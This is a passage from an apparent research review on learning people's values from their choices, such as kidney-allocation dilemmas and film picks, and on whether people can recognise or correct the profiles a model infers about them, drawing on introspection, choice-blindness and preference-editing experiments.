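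Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions while they talked. One had said that working hours should not matter, then began using them as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Explaining a choice can apparently change the preference the interviewer is trying to record.

### Rankings without exact weights

After the comparisons, Keswani and colleagues showed participants five strategies and asked how well each matched their own, from "not at all" to "perfectly". The strategies were following one's gut, choosing the least regrettable option, choosing the most satisfying one, using if-then rules with cutoffs, and giving each attribute a weight and adding these up. Most participants said weights matched best, followed by if-then rules. But when the interviewer asked about the weights, people could say which attributes counted more but couldn't give precise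 numbers.

Some people can rank the attributes but can't give them exact weights, probably because exact weights set an exchange rate between attributes. If one dependent has a weight of 0.6 and one year of life has a weight of 0.1, then a dependent is worth six years. Someone who considers dependents only when the years are close has no such rate, because once the difference in years is large enough, no number of dependents would change the decision. Someone whose weight on waiting time depends on the other attributes has many rates. Both can rank the attributes honestly, and it would be unreasonable to conclude that they lack self-knowledge because they can't name a number.

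Participants also often confused their own strategy with the one they would recommend as a policy. The interview encouraged this by having them imagine joining a hospital committee and proposing the rules. But people who reject a profile may confuse the two as well. Some participants clearly distinguished them, saying they suspected that being parents biased them towards patients with children and hoped that an AI would be more objective.

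The interviews covered few people and only three comparisons each, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have left out considerations that influenced them. The researchers found the five ready-made strategies less informative than the reasons people gave while deciding. This suggests building a profile by asking people about particular choices rather than for a general description.

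### Questions chosen to suit the model

Long surveys are tiring, so designers often use active learning, in which a program chooses each question based on the previous answers. The program typically asks about pairs for which its current model's prediction is least certain, because those answers should improve the model most. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, argue that this reduces the number of questions needed only if the person's preferences are stable, the model has roughly the right form, and the answers are not too noisy.

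They tested each assumption on simulated people, using at most 50 comparisons chosen either by one of two active methods or at random. While the assumptions held, both active methods learned faster than random questioning. When a person's priorities changed after ten questions, the better active method, which was Bayesian, recovered quickly if there were only five attributes. With ten attributes and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse. The methods had used the early questions to learn about distinctions that mattered under the old priorities, and the old answers continued to influence which questions came next.

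Active questioning also lost much of its advantage when the simulated people followed if-then rules but the program assumed they used weighted sums. It was then at best marginally better than random questioning, and with few attributes it was sometimes worse.

The results are more encouraging for noise that affects only the final answer. Such noise matters most in close calls, which are the questions active learning selects and the ones on which real people waver most. The Bayesian method still beat random questions under this noise, but it lost nearly all its advantage when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next. Shifting priorities are therefore a bigger problem for active learning than wavering on close calls, and *Moral Change or Noise?* found signs of both.

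A designer who expects people to dispute their profiles has another reason to include some random questions. Answers collected to refine one model may be poorly suited to testing another, such as one that considers whether a patient has dependents instead of how many.

### What people report and what the model learns

Participants who finished all five sessions of *Moral Change or Noise?* rated how strongly each of the eight attributes had influenced them, from −3 (strongly against a patient) to 3 (strongly in favour), and ranked all eight. They could also describe their strategy in words. Keswani and colleagues compared these reports with each attribute's importance in a model fitted to the person's choices.

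On the ratings, the gap between reported and learned importance was larger for people with stable answers than for people with unstable ones. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people with stable answers based their choices on very few attributes but still reported several others as relevant. People with unstable answers used many attributes and reported this. If this is right, a consistent person might reject an accurate profile because it leaves out attributes they believe they considered.

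This is weak evidence, however. The difference between the groups was borderline (p = 0.05), at most 132 people answered these questions, and the groups did not differ significantly in their rankings or written strategies. The rating scale could also produce the result by itself. Suppose a woman knows that her choices depend 80% on years of life and 10% each on dependents and waiting time. The most lopsided ratings she can give while still mentioning all three are 3, 1 and 1, which translate into 60%, 20% and 20%. Someone who uses four attributes equally can report that exactly. Rankings avoid this problem, which may be why they showed no clear difference between the groups.

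Asking for exchange rates would be more precise. In the interview study, Keswani and colleagues suggest leaving one value blank and asking people to fill in the value that would give the two patients an equal claim. Economists call such an answer a valuation and have long known that valuations can conflict with choices. In experiments with gambles, people often choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Many researchers have concluded that people construct their preferences when asked, rather than having stable ones.

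*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow if one task is noisier than the other. The same argument applies to kidneys. Suppose a woman always thinks that a dependent child counts as much as six extra years of life. Her judgment varies around six with a standard deviation of four years when she chooses between patients, but only one year when she states a value. If one patient has a child and the other would gain five more years of life, she will choose the patient with the child 60% of the time. When asked for a value, she will name more than five years 84% of the time. If the two kinds of noise are independent, her choice and her stated value will contradict each other 43% of the time, although she has only one preference.

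If the noise is symmetric, a stable preference must put both percentages on the same side of 50%, as here. O'Donoghue and colleagues extended this reasoning to groups of people and applied it to 747 experiments on gambles. Between 80% and 90% were consistent with stable preferences, but those tests easily miss instability. When the researchers used data that linked each person's choices to that person's valuations, and assumed normal distributions, they rejected stable average preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of experiments. Choices looked more cautious than valuations in about half of the sets and less cautious in the other half.

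A single disagreement between someone's choices and their own account is therefore weak evidence that they misunderstand themselves or that the model is wrong. Asking both questions repeatedly is more informative. If the woman chooses the patient with the child in 60% of many trials, but nearly always says that a child counts for less than five years, symmetric noise around a single preference can't explain the conflict. Either one of her answers is biased, or she values the child differently when she has to choose.

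## Psychological experiments on whether people know why they chose

Someone who reads a results page and says "that isn't me" is making a claim about what caused their choices. Psychologists have tested for about half a century whether people can make such claims accurately. The best-known early experiments suggested that they usually can't, but newer experiments that are much more like preference learning suggest that they often can. People also agree with descriptions that are false or that would fit almost anyone, so accepting a profile can be much weaker evidence than rejecting it.

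### The case against introspection

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson report asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether the position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

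Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people sometimes get their reasons wrong. They also proposed that someone explaining a judgment works out which causes would be plausible instead of consulting a memory of making it. For example, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies weren't there. People get many of their ideas about causes from their culture, so a stranger could often give the same explanation.

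An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows tested this. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee during the interview or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged four of the applicant's qualities and estimated how much each fact had influenced them. Observers who never saw the file made the same estimates from short descriptions of the facts. The table shows how the readers' estimates correlated with the facts' actual effects and with the observers' guesses:

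| Judgment | Correlation with actual effects | Correlation with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that grades should count, but the observers were just as accurate. Neither group was accurate about the other three judgments. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argued that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

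If this account applies to value profiles, the woman may have rejected the weight on fitness because fitness seems a bad reason to save anyone. She would then reject it just as firmly even if it had influenced her choices. Her answer would show what people generally consider a good reason, which the designers could have learned from someone who had never seen her choices.

### Weaknesses in the early evidence

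Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they predicted the effects no better than their participants did. They also say that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and that their studies don't show that people could never be accurate.

The choice in the stockings study was also unusual, because there was no good reason to prefer any of the pairs. People were asked which pair was best, so they had to break a tie and then justify their pick. The study is good evidence that people invent reasons for tie-breaks, but much weaker evidence about choices in which the options differ in ways that matter to the person.

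In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such tasks, memorising a related pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer (here, the brand Tide) from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs, and instead said, for instance, that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. But if 10% would have given the expected answer anyway, about half of those who gave it after memorising the pair didn't need the pair, and their explanations could be correct, although nobody can tell from a single answer whether the pair made the difference.

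The readers in the job experiment had a similar problem. Each saw only one version of the file, so she couldn't compare her ratings with those she would have given if the applicant hadn't spilled the coffee. The correlations also rest on just five facts, so a correlation of 0.14 is statistically compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. A person who has answered a hundred dilemmas is in a better position to explain her choices, because she has seen fitness vary many times, and the fitted weights describe her own choices instead of the average effect on a group.

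Newell and Shanks reviewed this and later research in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). They argue that researchers have exaggerated unconscious influences, partly because they tested people's awareness poorly. In a commentary on the review, *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (2014), Rakow points out that such tests compare two reconstructions of the same decision process, one inferred statistically from the person's choices and the other drawn from their answers to a questionnaire. Either reconstruction can be wrong. The man who cared whether a kidney patient had any dependents, but not how many, would appear to lack self-knowledge only because the model could not represent his rule.

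### Picking out one's own weights

Researchers have used the decisions of doctors, stockbrokers and students to estimate how much weight they gave each piece of information, then asked them which information had mattered. Harries (1995) summarises this work in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*. People's stated weights usually correlated moderately with the estimated ones, but were spread too evenly. In a study of 131 people who judged countries on four pieces of information, 98% said they had used all four, but according to the fitted models only 26% had.

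Nisbett and Wilson called the earlier studies a "lonely outcropping of accuracy". They suspected that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could report their weights only because their training had taught them what the weights should be. This explanation is less convincing for the students in Reilly and Doherty's two experiments, who judged job offers or possible roommates.

In their 1989 experiment, 40 students judged jobs described by 19 pieces of information. Harries reports that the students' ratings of importance had an average correlation of 0.20 with the fitted weights when they gave the ratings before judging any jobs, and 0.44 when they gave them afterwards. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) had 77 students judge potential roommates. The average correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.92, depending on how many pieces of information there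 were and whether these varied together. (The figures may be on a transformed scale, in which case 0.92 means a correlation of 0.73.)

Reilly and Doherty also showed the students everybody's weights and asked them to find their own. In both experiments, the students picked out their own far more often than chance would predict. Many of them could therefore recognise weights that they had stated only roughly.

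Recognising a profile is easier than stating weights, partly because stating a weight means turning a tendency into a number. People are bad at judging the strength of relationships, even in data unrelated to themselves. Harries cites research in which people didn't notice correlations of 0.2 and 0.4 and described 0.6 and 0.8 as small. To recognise their profile, people only need to know something that distinguishes it from the others. If years of life account for 80% of a woman's decisions about kidneys, she may not know whether the figure is 80% or 50%, but she can look for the chart in which that bar is the tallest. Picking the right chart may therefore show only that she knows which attribute matters most to her. If every chart had the same tallest bar, she might do no better than chance.

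Harries ran a similar test with 32 British family doctors, on average ten months after they had made decisions about hypothetical patients. Each doctor looked at twelve bar charts of weights, one of which was fitted to their own decisions, and picked the three most likely to be theirs. If the doctors had picked at random, 25% would have included their own chart. For decisions about cholesterol-lowering drugs, 17 of 30 doctors (57%) included it. For decisions about preventing migraine, 12 of 30 (40%) did.

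Some of these doctors must have found their own chart by luck. If each doctor either recognised the chart or guessed, about 42% recognised it in the cholesterol task and 20% in the migraine task. The doctors' weights were more alike for migraine, which probably made recognition harder. Doctors who found their own chart were not significantly better at stating their weights than those who didn't. In the cholesterol task, the average correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.68 for doctors who found their chart and 0.63 for the others.

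The doctors were no better at identifying the weights they had stated ten months earlier, with 18 of 30 succeeding for cholesterol and 12 of 30 for migraine. Those who succeeded tended to have stated weights similar to the other doctors'. Harries suggests that doctors may pick the chart that looks most like good medical practice. A doctor with conventional weights would then succeed without remembering or knowing them. People choosing among value profiles could make the same mistake by picking the most respectable one.

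*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) describes an experiment in which 30 doctors had to select each piece of information they wanted to see about a patient. Their ratings of importance matched what they had looked at better than what had affected their decisions. If people in general know what they looked at better than how much it affected them, the claim "I never looked at who was fit" deserves more trust than "I looked, but it made no difference", and people may endorse a trait merely because they paid attention to it.

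### Reporting the weights behind a hundred choices

The strongest evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies. Each participant made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films. The options differed on nine attributes, such as size and traffic for homes, or plot and dialogue for films. Participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. In the film study, they also had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen, which gave them a reason to choose seriously.

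Morris and colleagues fitted several models of how people choose. In the standard one, people weigh all the attributes and add them up. The others described common shortcuts, such as using a single attribute, counting all relevant attributes equally, or noting only which option is better on an attribute and not by how much. The standard model best described only 40% of people. Earlier studies had fitted it to everybody, so they may have attributed the model's errors to the people.

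To find out whether the participants knew more than an outsider could work out, the researchers recruited 300 observers for each of two comparisons and, after exclusions, analysed the answers of just over 200 in each. Each observer saw all the choices of one participant and earned a bonus for reporting that person's weights and shortcuts accurately. This is a harder standard than Nisbett and Bellows used, since their observers had only a summary of the facts. The table gives the average correlation between reported and fitted weights:

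| Choices | Participants | Participants who used several attributes | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | about 0.63 |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | about 0.32 |

About half the participants in the home studies had relied on only one attribute, which is easy to report, so one column covers only people who used several. Leaving out the single-attribute participants hardly changed the result. People were less accurate about their method of choosing. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

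Decision researchers did not expect people to know their weights this well. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 of them, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by only three researchers.

The advantage over observers matters most for preference learning. A program already has the person's choices, so the person's answer adds nothing if an observer could infer it from those choices. Participants' reports explained twice as much of the variation in fitted weights as observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films. Morris and colleagues can't rule out that people remembered past decisions or relied on theories about themselves, instead of observing their own thinking. But experience with renting homes or choosing films didn't make people more accurate, which counts against this explanation. Either way, a designer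 can use accurate self-knowledge to correct a profile.

How much a rejection should count also depends on the size of the weight. On a scale from −1 to 1, reported and fitted weights differed by about 0.13 on average for homes and 0.21 for films. If a model gives fitness a weight of 0.1 and the woman says it should be zero, an ordinary error in her report could explain the difference. If the weight is 0.8, an error that large is unlikely, and the designers should check for confounded attributes.

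Some participants were almost perfectly accurate and others did worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics that Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted who would be accurate, including how much insight people reported having on questionnaires. A person's general belief in their own self-knowledge is therefore a poor reason to trust their rejection of the values a model infers.

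A thesis by Farber (2026) reports much worse self-knowledge about food. Among 471 people who made 27 choices between foods with nine attributes, only 12.9% ranked highest the attribute that mattered most in their choices. Ranking at random would do so 11% of the time. But 27 choices are very few for estimating nine weights. Morris and colleagues used 100 after finding in simulations that they needed a large number. Many of Farber's mismatches may therefore come from errors in the fitted weights. The problem is worse for a website that fits a profile to thirteen dilemmas.

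People might also know less about their moral choices than about their taste in homes. Morris and colleagues showed participants the attributes in a table, told them in advance to notice how they were choosing, and asked about matters few people have reason to hide. They warn that people may not want to notice, or admit, the biases that influence their choices about other people. Those who overlook a bias may still be confident. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross argue that people trust their own introspections about what influenced them more than they trust other people's. Someone who looks inward and finds no prejudice may therefore be sincere but mistaken in rejecting the profile.

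### How easily people agree

These findings come from reports that people gave without seeing a profile. A results page shows people an answer, and several experiments have found that people readily accept answers they are shown.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two faces in 15 pairs of photographs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to details found only in the photograph they had been handed. The researchers call this choice blindness.

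People will do the same with their moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg had 160 people rate statements on a paper survey, then secretly reversed two of the statements. When participants went back over their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of their original answer.

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall and colleagues, 2013), a version run during a Swedish election campaign, comes closest to showing people a false value profile. The researchers altered participants' answers about political issues, then combined the answers into a score that put each participant in the opposing camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the score.

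Choice blindness does not contradict the findings of Morris and colleagues. People who explain a choice they never made are starting from a false record, and it is usually sensible to trust a record over one's memory of a quick decision. They may also know their general priorities well but forget which of two similar faces they picked. The experiments do show that people can defer to a page that begins "your choices show that…" over their own memory. Some participants have similarly deferred to a chatbot's reading of their values.

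Accepting a false answer can also change what people think later. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* that participants' opinions were still shifted towards the altered answers a week later. The shift was larger among those who had given arguments for the altered answers. A results page that asks people to explain why a trait fits them could therefore produce some of the agreement it records.

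People also accept vague, mildly flattering descriptions of themselves without being shown a false record. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and a week later handed each of them what looked like an individual result. All the results were identical, and Forer had taken most of the statements from an astrology book. The students rated the description's accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average, and every one of them could honestly have said that it fit. People would probably give a similar rating to a description of their values that included a line such as "you care about fairness, but you can be practical when you have to".

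Even an unstated profile can influence how people see themselves. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) studied advertisements that people believed an advertiser had chosen based on their online behaviour. Such an advertisement implies that the viewer has a certain trait. One for an environmentally friendly product, for example, suggests that the viewer cares about the environment. People who thought the advertiser had targeted them came to see themselves as having more of the implied trait, and became more interested in buying the product. This happened only if the trait was plausibly connected to their past behaviour. A profile inferred from someone's own choices nearly always has such a connection, even when it identifies the wrong attribute.

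### Measuring what an answer is worth

The rate at which people accept their own profile says little until somebody also measures how often they accept a wrong one. If the model's profile is either right or wrong, a "yes" changes the odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{yes})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{yes})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

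Suppose 90% of people accept a correct profile and 80% accept an incorrect one. If a profile has an even chance of being correct, a person's acceptance raises that chance only to 53%, while a rejection lowers it to 33%, because people reject incorrect profiles twice as often as correct ones. So when people agree easily, their rejections are more informative than their acceptances.

Designers can measure these rates by mixing real profiles with decoys. Another participant's profile is a good decoy because it is as specific and believable as the person's own, but it may be too easy to reject. The errors that matter in practice usually affect one trait in an otherwise accurate profile, so designers also need decoys that change only the disputed trait. The woman could see one profile that gives all the weight to youth and another that splits it between youth and fitness. If she can tell her own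 profile from a stranger's but can't tell these two apart, her answer can't settle whether fitness mattered.

It is harder to be sure that the profile treated as correct is accurate. The safest choice is to test people whose dilemmas varied the attributes independently and whose fitted weights were similar in two separate sessions. Observers who have seen the same choices should also try to pick out the profile. If they succeed as often as the person does, asking the person has added no information beyond the choices.

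How people describe their values also depends on when they are asked. Reilly and Doherty's students described their weights more accurately after making their judgments than before, while the experiments on altered answers and targeted advertisements suggest that seeing a profile can change a person's account of themselves. The best time to ask is therefore after people have made their choices and before they see the profile. Some participants should still see the profile first, because if their accounts are closer to it than those of people who reported beforehand, the difference measures how much the profile influenced them.

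The person running the test should not know which profile is real. Harries realised she might have given the first eight doctors unintended cues, because she had looked up their charts shortly before the test. For the others, she prepared the materials well in advance and sealed the answers in envelopes. The two groups' success rates did not differ significantly, but with only eight doctors in the first group, the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

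Finally, the real profiles and the decoys should include some unflattering traits and be equally unflattering. Otherwise, people could find their own profile by picking the nicest, or reject it because it is the only unflattering one. The results may show that answers about some traits provide almost no information. Suppose 75% of people deny favouring fit people when they don't, and 70% deny it when they do. If the model has a 50% chance of being wrong about this trait, a denial raises that chance only to 52%. The designers would learn far more from a few extra dilemmas in which only fitness varies.

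## Experiments that show people their inferred profile

Researchers have rarely inferred people's values from their choices, let the same people correct the result, and then checked whether the corrections helped predict other choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this with 899 participants who judged moral dilemmas or chose films, about two thirds of whom could make corrections. In every condition that allowed corrections, people preferred the corrected profile to one based on their choices alone. This held even in a condition where the corrections had not improved the model's predictions, so preferring a profile doesn't show that it is more accurate.

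### From reasons to ten named dimensions

The method, called weights to words, takes its named dimensions from reasons that a language model writes. The model gives five reasons for choosing each option in 100 pairs, and is instructed to give general tastes that would apply to many pairs. It then merges the 1,000 reasons into about 50 themes, and the themes into ten dimensions. For dilemmas, the dimensions are privacy, tradition adherence, moral integrity, social harmony, informality, efficiency, financial prudence, decisiveness, creativity and structure preference. For films, they include humour, action, suspense and family-friendly content.

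The program then needs a way to measure what each name refers to. For privacy, the language model compares options two at a time and either picks the one that involves more privacy or marks the difference as negligible. A Bradley–Terry model converts these judgments into a privacy score for each option, much as chess federations convert game results into ratings. A regression then finds the direction that best predicts these scores from the option's embedding, the 4,096 numbers that represent its text. The program can then calculate how much any two options differ in privacy without more judgments, and it has to learn only ten weights per person instead of 4,096.

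The ten directions cover about 15% of the variation among the options. Someone might pick a film for its director, or because they have already seen the other one. Neither reason is on the list, and the interface gave people no way to add it.

### Three inferences after every choice

Each participant made 20 choices. In the dilemma study, they picked the action that was "more ethical or understandable", and in the film study, they picked the film they would rather watch right now. A third of the participants only made choices. After each choice, the others saw three short inferences, such as "You value Tradition Adherence". These covered the dimensions on which the two options differed most, with stronger wording for larger differences. One group could affirm or remove each inference. Another group could re-rate it on five levels, which ran from "downplay" to "prioritize" for dilemmas and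 from "prefer to skip" to "love" for films.

People were therefore correcting guesses about single choices, and they didn't see a whole profile until the end. Affirming a guess adds only confirmation, because the program had already derived the guess from the choice. Removing a guess does add information, but it can mean different things. Suppose a man who loves comedies picks a funny science-fiction film for its spaceships. He removes "You like Humor Intensity" because humour didn't decide this choice, and the program records a zero, as it would for a man who is indifferent to humour. If he could re-rate the inference instead of removing it, he could choose "love" to report his general taste.

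### How an edit changes the weights

The program turns the edits into a target for the weights. For each dimension, it averages the values of the levels the person accepted or chose, over all the times the dimension appeared. A removal or the middle level counts as zero. The program then scales the ten averages together until they are as large overall as the weights it had fitted to the choices alone. Write $\bar\theta$ for this target and $P_t(\theta)$ for the probability that a set of weights $\theta$ gives to the person's choice on trial $t$. The final weights are the ones that minimise

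$$-\sum_{t=1}^{20} \log P_t(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

The first two terms penalize poor predictions and large weights. The third term grows as the weights move away from the target, so $\mu$ sets how much the edits count relative to the choices. At $\mu = 0$ the edits have no effect. The edits act as a prior, like the designer's assumptions discussed earlier, except that they come from the person.

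Consider again the woman who always means to save the younger of two people. She saw ten pairs in which the younger person was also fitter, and slipped once. Suppose she affirms youth every time she picks the younger person and removes every inference about fitness. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\mu = 1$, her profile changes like this:

| Profile | Weight on youth | Weight on fitness | Saves the younger person if fitter | Saves the younger person if less fit |
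|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 1.09 | 1.09 | 90% | 50% |
| Choices and edits | 1.75 | 0.22 | 88% | 82% |

Her choices keep the sum of the two weights near 2, and her edits almost entirely determine how that sum is divided. Even if the program counted the edits a tenth as much ($\mu = 0.1$), the weights would be 1.78 and 0.37.

A true correction should have this effect. But a neighbour who had picked the same people for their fitness, and didn't want to admit it, could make the same edits and would get the same weights. The calculation is the same whether an edit is true or false, and the choices can counteract a false edit only if the attributes vary separately.

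Other designers set a rule for whether to trust the user's statements or the system's inferences. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommendation system that infers a user's interests, lists them in plain language, and lets the user edit them. The user's explicit edits take precedence over anything the system inferred.

### What the edits added

To measure accuracy, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted the model to all but one of a person's choices, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for every choice. With 20 choices, a five-percentage-point increase in accuracy means one more correct prediction per person.

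The named dimensions made the largest difference. Among people who only made choices, they raised accuracy by 8.1 points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films compared with ten random directions in the same space, or about one and a half more correct predictions out of 20. But random directions are a weak baseline. The researchers also tried the ten directions along which the options vary most, which have no names. These predicted film choices about as well as the named dimensions and dilemma choices somewhat worse. For films, the gain seems to come from using directions in which films really differ. The names are still useful because people can't correct a weight on a direction that has no name.

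The edits added less. The table below compares models with edits to models that used the same named dimensions without edits. The last two columns are based on ratings on six-point scales, and positive numbers mean that people favoured the model with edits.

| Study and type of edit | Accuracy gain, tuned settings | Accuracy gain, live settings | Preference for edited profile | Preference for edited model's prediction |
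|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, re-rate | +2.3 | +1.1 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, re-rate | +2.6 | +0.5 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

The two accuracy columns differ because the researchers had to choose $\lambda$ and $\mu$ before the experiment so they could show people profiles on the spot. Afterwards, they tuned the settings on some participants' data and tested them on other participants' data. The tuned figures are the better guide to how much edits can improve accuracy. But people judged profiles made with the live settings, and with those settings only the 1.8-point gain from affirm-or-remove edits on dilemmas was statistically reliable.

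The tuned result of −0.7 on films has a standard error of about 0.7, so it is compatible with no effect or a small loss, and any gain was probably below one point. Re-rating did better on films by 3.3 points, nearly three times the standard error of that difference. This may be because people often know their taste in films, but removals are ambiguous. Someone who removes humour may mean "that isn't why I picked this one", but the removal is treated as "I don't care about humour". On dilemmas, re-rating did worse by 2.2 points, a difference small enough to be chance.

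The 4.5-point gain on dilemmas may not all have come from people's self-knowledge. The model had to learn ten weights from only 20 choices. Even if someone made every choice by tossing a coin, there would be a 50% chance that some set of ten weights explained all 20. Pulling the weights of such a flexible model toward almost any sensible target can improve it, and a person who affirmed every inference would supply one, the average difference between the options they chose and those they rejected. The paper doesn't report a control in which the program affirmed every inference automatically, which would show how much of the gain remains without a person reviewing the inferences. The same procedure produced no gain on films, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

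The researchers also simulated people with known weights, who reported those weights correctly except for a 10% rate of slips. With the live study's settings, re-rating on dilemmas improved predictions by 5.7 points for the simulated people, compared with 1.1 for real people. The exact gap is uncertain because the simulations used only 50 people per condition. Real people may have misreported their priorities, or they may have had reasons that none of the ten dimensions covers.

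Edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. As choices accumulated, the models with and without edits converged. Edits are therefore most useful for new users, whose profiles are also the least reliable.

Statements tied to particular choices may be more useful than general ones. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), one method predicted people's rankings of chatbot replies using other people with similar stated priorities, and accuracy fell by 0.1 points.

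### Why people may prefer a profile that predicts no better

Across the four conditions, people did not like the edited profile more when it was more accurate. They liked it most for films, where the live settings had improved predictions least. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to put their taste in films into words. That could explain why they liked the edited film profile most, but it should also have made their edits more accurate.

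A simpler explanation is that people recognised their own edits. By the end of the film study, a participant might have told the page half a dozen times that they love humour. They then saw two bar charts of the same ten dimensions, one with humour near the top because of those edits. They could pick that chart just by remembering what they had done in the last ten minutes. The live settings made this easier by giving the edits a lot of influence.

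Some of the names are also flattering. Few people would remove "You prioritize Moral Integrity" when the other end of the scale describes someone who may compromise their ethics for convenience. People readily accept such descriptions of themselves (the Forer effect), and they may defend an answer they never gave (choice blindness).

Recognition does not explain all of the results, though. Participants also rated two predictions about new pairs, one from each model, and the researchers looked for pairs on which the models disagreed. People who had only made choices had no edits to recognise, yet they could tell better predictions from worse ones. They clearly favoured predictions based on the named dimensions over those based on random directions, by 1.46 points on dilemmas and 2.17 on films. People who had made edits also favoured the edited model's predictions, even in the film condition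 where editing did not improve accuracy. This is modest evidence that the edits contained something true, since a prediction about two new films is harder to recognise than a bar chart. But each person rated only one prediction per model, with the predicted answer already highlighted, and someone who had just said they love humour might find it more convincing when a model predicts they would choose a comedy.

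The accuracy test could also have missed a real improvement. The woman's edits moved her profile from an even split to one that is nearly right. On new pairs in which the younger person is again the fitter, the original and edited profiles both predict that she will save the younger one, and are right 90% of the time. Neither her correction nor her neighbour's false one would change the score on this test. The edits would affect accuracy only in crossed pairs, where the edited model would be right about her 90% of the time and about her neighbour 10% of the time.

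Confounding was less severe in the film and dilemma studies. The ten dimensions were nearly independent across each whole collection, but in one person's 20 choices they can easily correlate by chance, and a named dimension may correlate with something unnamed, such as how famous a film is. The left-out choices came from the same 20 and had the same format, so they were a poor test of whether an edit had moved weight to the right attribute. A better test would be to construct new pairs for which the edited and unedited models predict different choices, and have people choose before they see either prediction.

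### Profiles inferred from a month of chat

A profile can also come from ordinary conversation, without any forced choices. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat with a companion chatbot called Day in at least eight sessions over several weeks. Each participant sent about 159 messages on average. The researchers instructed Day to be a curious friend, without mentioning values. Participants also completed an established 57-question survey of 19 values, and a language model answered the same questions on their behalf, using only the chats. The researchers call their set of interview tasks the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit.

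Each participant then saw two unlabelled charts, one from their own survey answers and one from the model's. Fifteen thought the survey chart represented them better, and five preferred the model's. They chose before they could read the model's explanations, so those can't have persuaded the five. The survey is a sensible standard of comparison, but some of the five had grounds to distrust their own answers to it. One realised that she had misread several questions about leadership. Another said that Koreans tend to pick something in the middle, and that she would answer more like the model if she took the survey again.

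The model's scores and people's own scores had a correlation of about 0.58 across the values. The model's answer matched the person's exactly 30% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 64% of the time. Two people answering at random, with all six answers equally likely, would agree exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time.

A model's answers can be close to people's without distinguishing one person from another. For the value of developing one's own ideas, 75% of the model's answers were within one point of the person's, but agreement corrected for chance was almost zero (0.01). If nearly everyone claims to value independent thought, a model can score well by predicting that everyone does. For humility, agreement corrected for chance was 0.48, and the model did distinguish between people to some extent.

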